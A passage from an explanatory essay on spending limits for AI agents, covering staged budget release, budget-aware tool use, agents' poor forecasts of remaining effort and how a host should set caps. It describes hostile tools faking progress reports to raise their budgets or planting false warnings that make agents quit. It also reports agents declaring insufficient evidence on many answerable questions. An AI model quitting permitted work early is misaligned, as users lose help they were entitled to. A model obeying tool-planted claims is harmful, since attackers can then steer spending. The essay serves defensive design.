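Releasing money as the agent made progress, instead of setting a fixed cap, raised the average cost by 14% but cut the cost per completed task by a third. Part of the difference came from the order of the runs. The fixed-cap version completed 4 of 12 tasks when it ran first, and 9 of 12 when it ran second and could use text already in the provider's cache. The version that released money on progress completed 11 of 12 in either position.

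The comparison also gave the staged-release version more money. A fixed cap of 16 cents might have done just as well on these tasks, but the researchers did not test one. Staged release should have an advantage under attack, because a run that makes no progress stops at 10 cents instead of 16, but this test included no attacks.

The scheme works only if the host checks progress itself. If the host released money whenever a tool reported that seven of ten steps were complete, a hostile tool could raise its own budget by making that report falsely. The host can't rely on the agent's report either, because an honest agent may repeat what the tool told it. In the system built by Chen and colleagues, the agent can't see the test for completing a subtask, and the host won't accept proof of completion from an earlier run.

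The choice of milestones matters for the same reason. "The agent has read page 7" is a poor milestone if the hostile server supplies the pages. "The program now passes its tests" is better if neither the agent nor the tool can change the tests. If a task has no good milestones, the owner has to set a fixed limit or ask a person to judge.

### Do agents spend a stated budget well?

Many hosts could tell the agent how much of its budget is left. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for web search agents in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* by adding the number of used and remaining tool calls after each tool result. Accuracy rose by 1 to 3 percentage points for all three models on three sets of difficult questions. The next table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on one of these sets, BrowseComp.

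| Agent | Budget for each tool | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told its budget | 10 calls | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| Not told its budget | 100 calls | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| Told its budget | 10 calls | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

The informed agent matched the accuracy of an agent with ten times the budget, at 31% lower cost. But when both the informed and uninformed agents had a budget of ten calls, the informed one spent 31% more. Liu and colleagues wanted to stop agents from giving up with calls to spare, so they told the agent to make the best use of its resources. That instruction helps on a hard question but could lead the agent to waste more on a hostile page.

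Agents do much worse when they have to choose between cheap and expensive tools. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 304 tasks and a price list on which a local search cost 18 units, a deep research tool 260 and a call to a person 520. Claude Sonnet overspent on 74% of the questions that a cheap search could answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 99%. GPT-5.4 underspent, never using deep research on the 115 questions that required it. Raising its budget from too little for the expensive tools to more than enough increased the share of tasks on which it used them only from 0% to 3%.

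Skill at dividing an abstract budget may not carry over to practical decisions. *AllocBench* (2026) reports that leading models could divide a budget sensibly in an abstract exercise but not when they had to decide whether a reusable tool was worth building. Training on the abstract exercise didn't necessarily help with that decision.

Rationing effort is hard partly because models misjudge how much work remains. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded agents working on puzzles, searches, software problems and warehouse management, then replayed each run and asked the model after every turn how much more budget it would need. All five models underestimated more often than they overestimated. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

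The models' warnings that a task was impossible were still useful. The researchers calculated what would have happened if the host had stopped each run at the first such warning.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms, as a share of predictions in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 4.9% |
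| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 2.2% |

Stopping early would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings exclude the cost of asking. The model rereads the history for each question, so asking after every turn could nearly double the input before any discount for cached text.

Training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at predicting whether it would solve a puzzle from 25.5% to about 90%, but its estimates of the remaining effort stayed poor. When Lin and colleagues tested trained models on a different kind of task, the models kept only 17 to 36% of their score.

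### The agent's judgement and the host's limits

These experiments used ordinary tasks, and a hostile tool would probably make the agent's forecasts even more optimistic. A host that relied on the agent's judgement alone would be trusting forecasts that the attacker could influence. But long before the money runs out, the agent can notice problems that a spending counter can't detect, such as that a library has been abandoned or that the last three searches returned the same page.

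The host can safely use this information to control spending if it lets the agent stop early but never raise its own limit. An attacker can still cause an outage by making the agent stop early, as false compliance warnings did in Xiao's experiment. For important work, the host should therefore run a cheap independent check or hand the task over when the agent tries to stop, rather than treat the task as finished.

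Strict limits also harm people with honest but difficult requests. The fixed 10-cent cap interrupted 9 of 24 legitimate tasks. Agents can also give up too soon without being cut off. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 reported insufficient evidence on 47% of the questions that had an answer, and Gemini did so on 59%. People with unusual or poorly documented problems lose the most, and they may also have the fewest other places to get help.

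The right limit depends on how common attacks are. In the $4 example, with no person available to take over, stopping after 10 steps instead of 35 saves $2.50 on each hostile task. It also loses about 31 cents on the average honest task, because the agent abandons some that it would have finished. The stricter limit saves money overall only if more than about one task in nine is hostile. Few owners are likely to face that many attacks across all their work, but the share could be far higher among tasks that involve one suspicious website. This favours a generous limit in general and a stricter one for sources that have already caused trouble.

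An agent that has to stop can still reduce the harm by saving its partial work, explaining which step failed and asking the user to approve more spending. The user may know that the task really is difficult, or that the answer is no longer worth the money. But the same plausible messages that misled the agent can mislead the user, so the host should show the user what it has verified and what the task has cost so far, next to the agent's own account.
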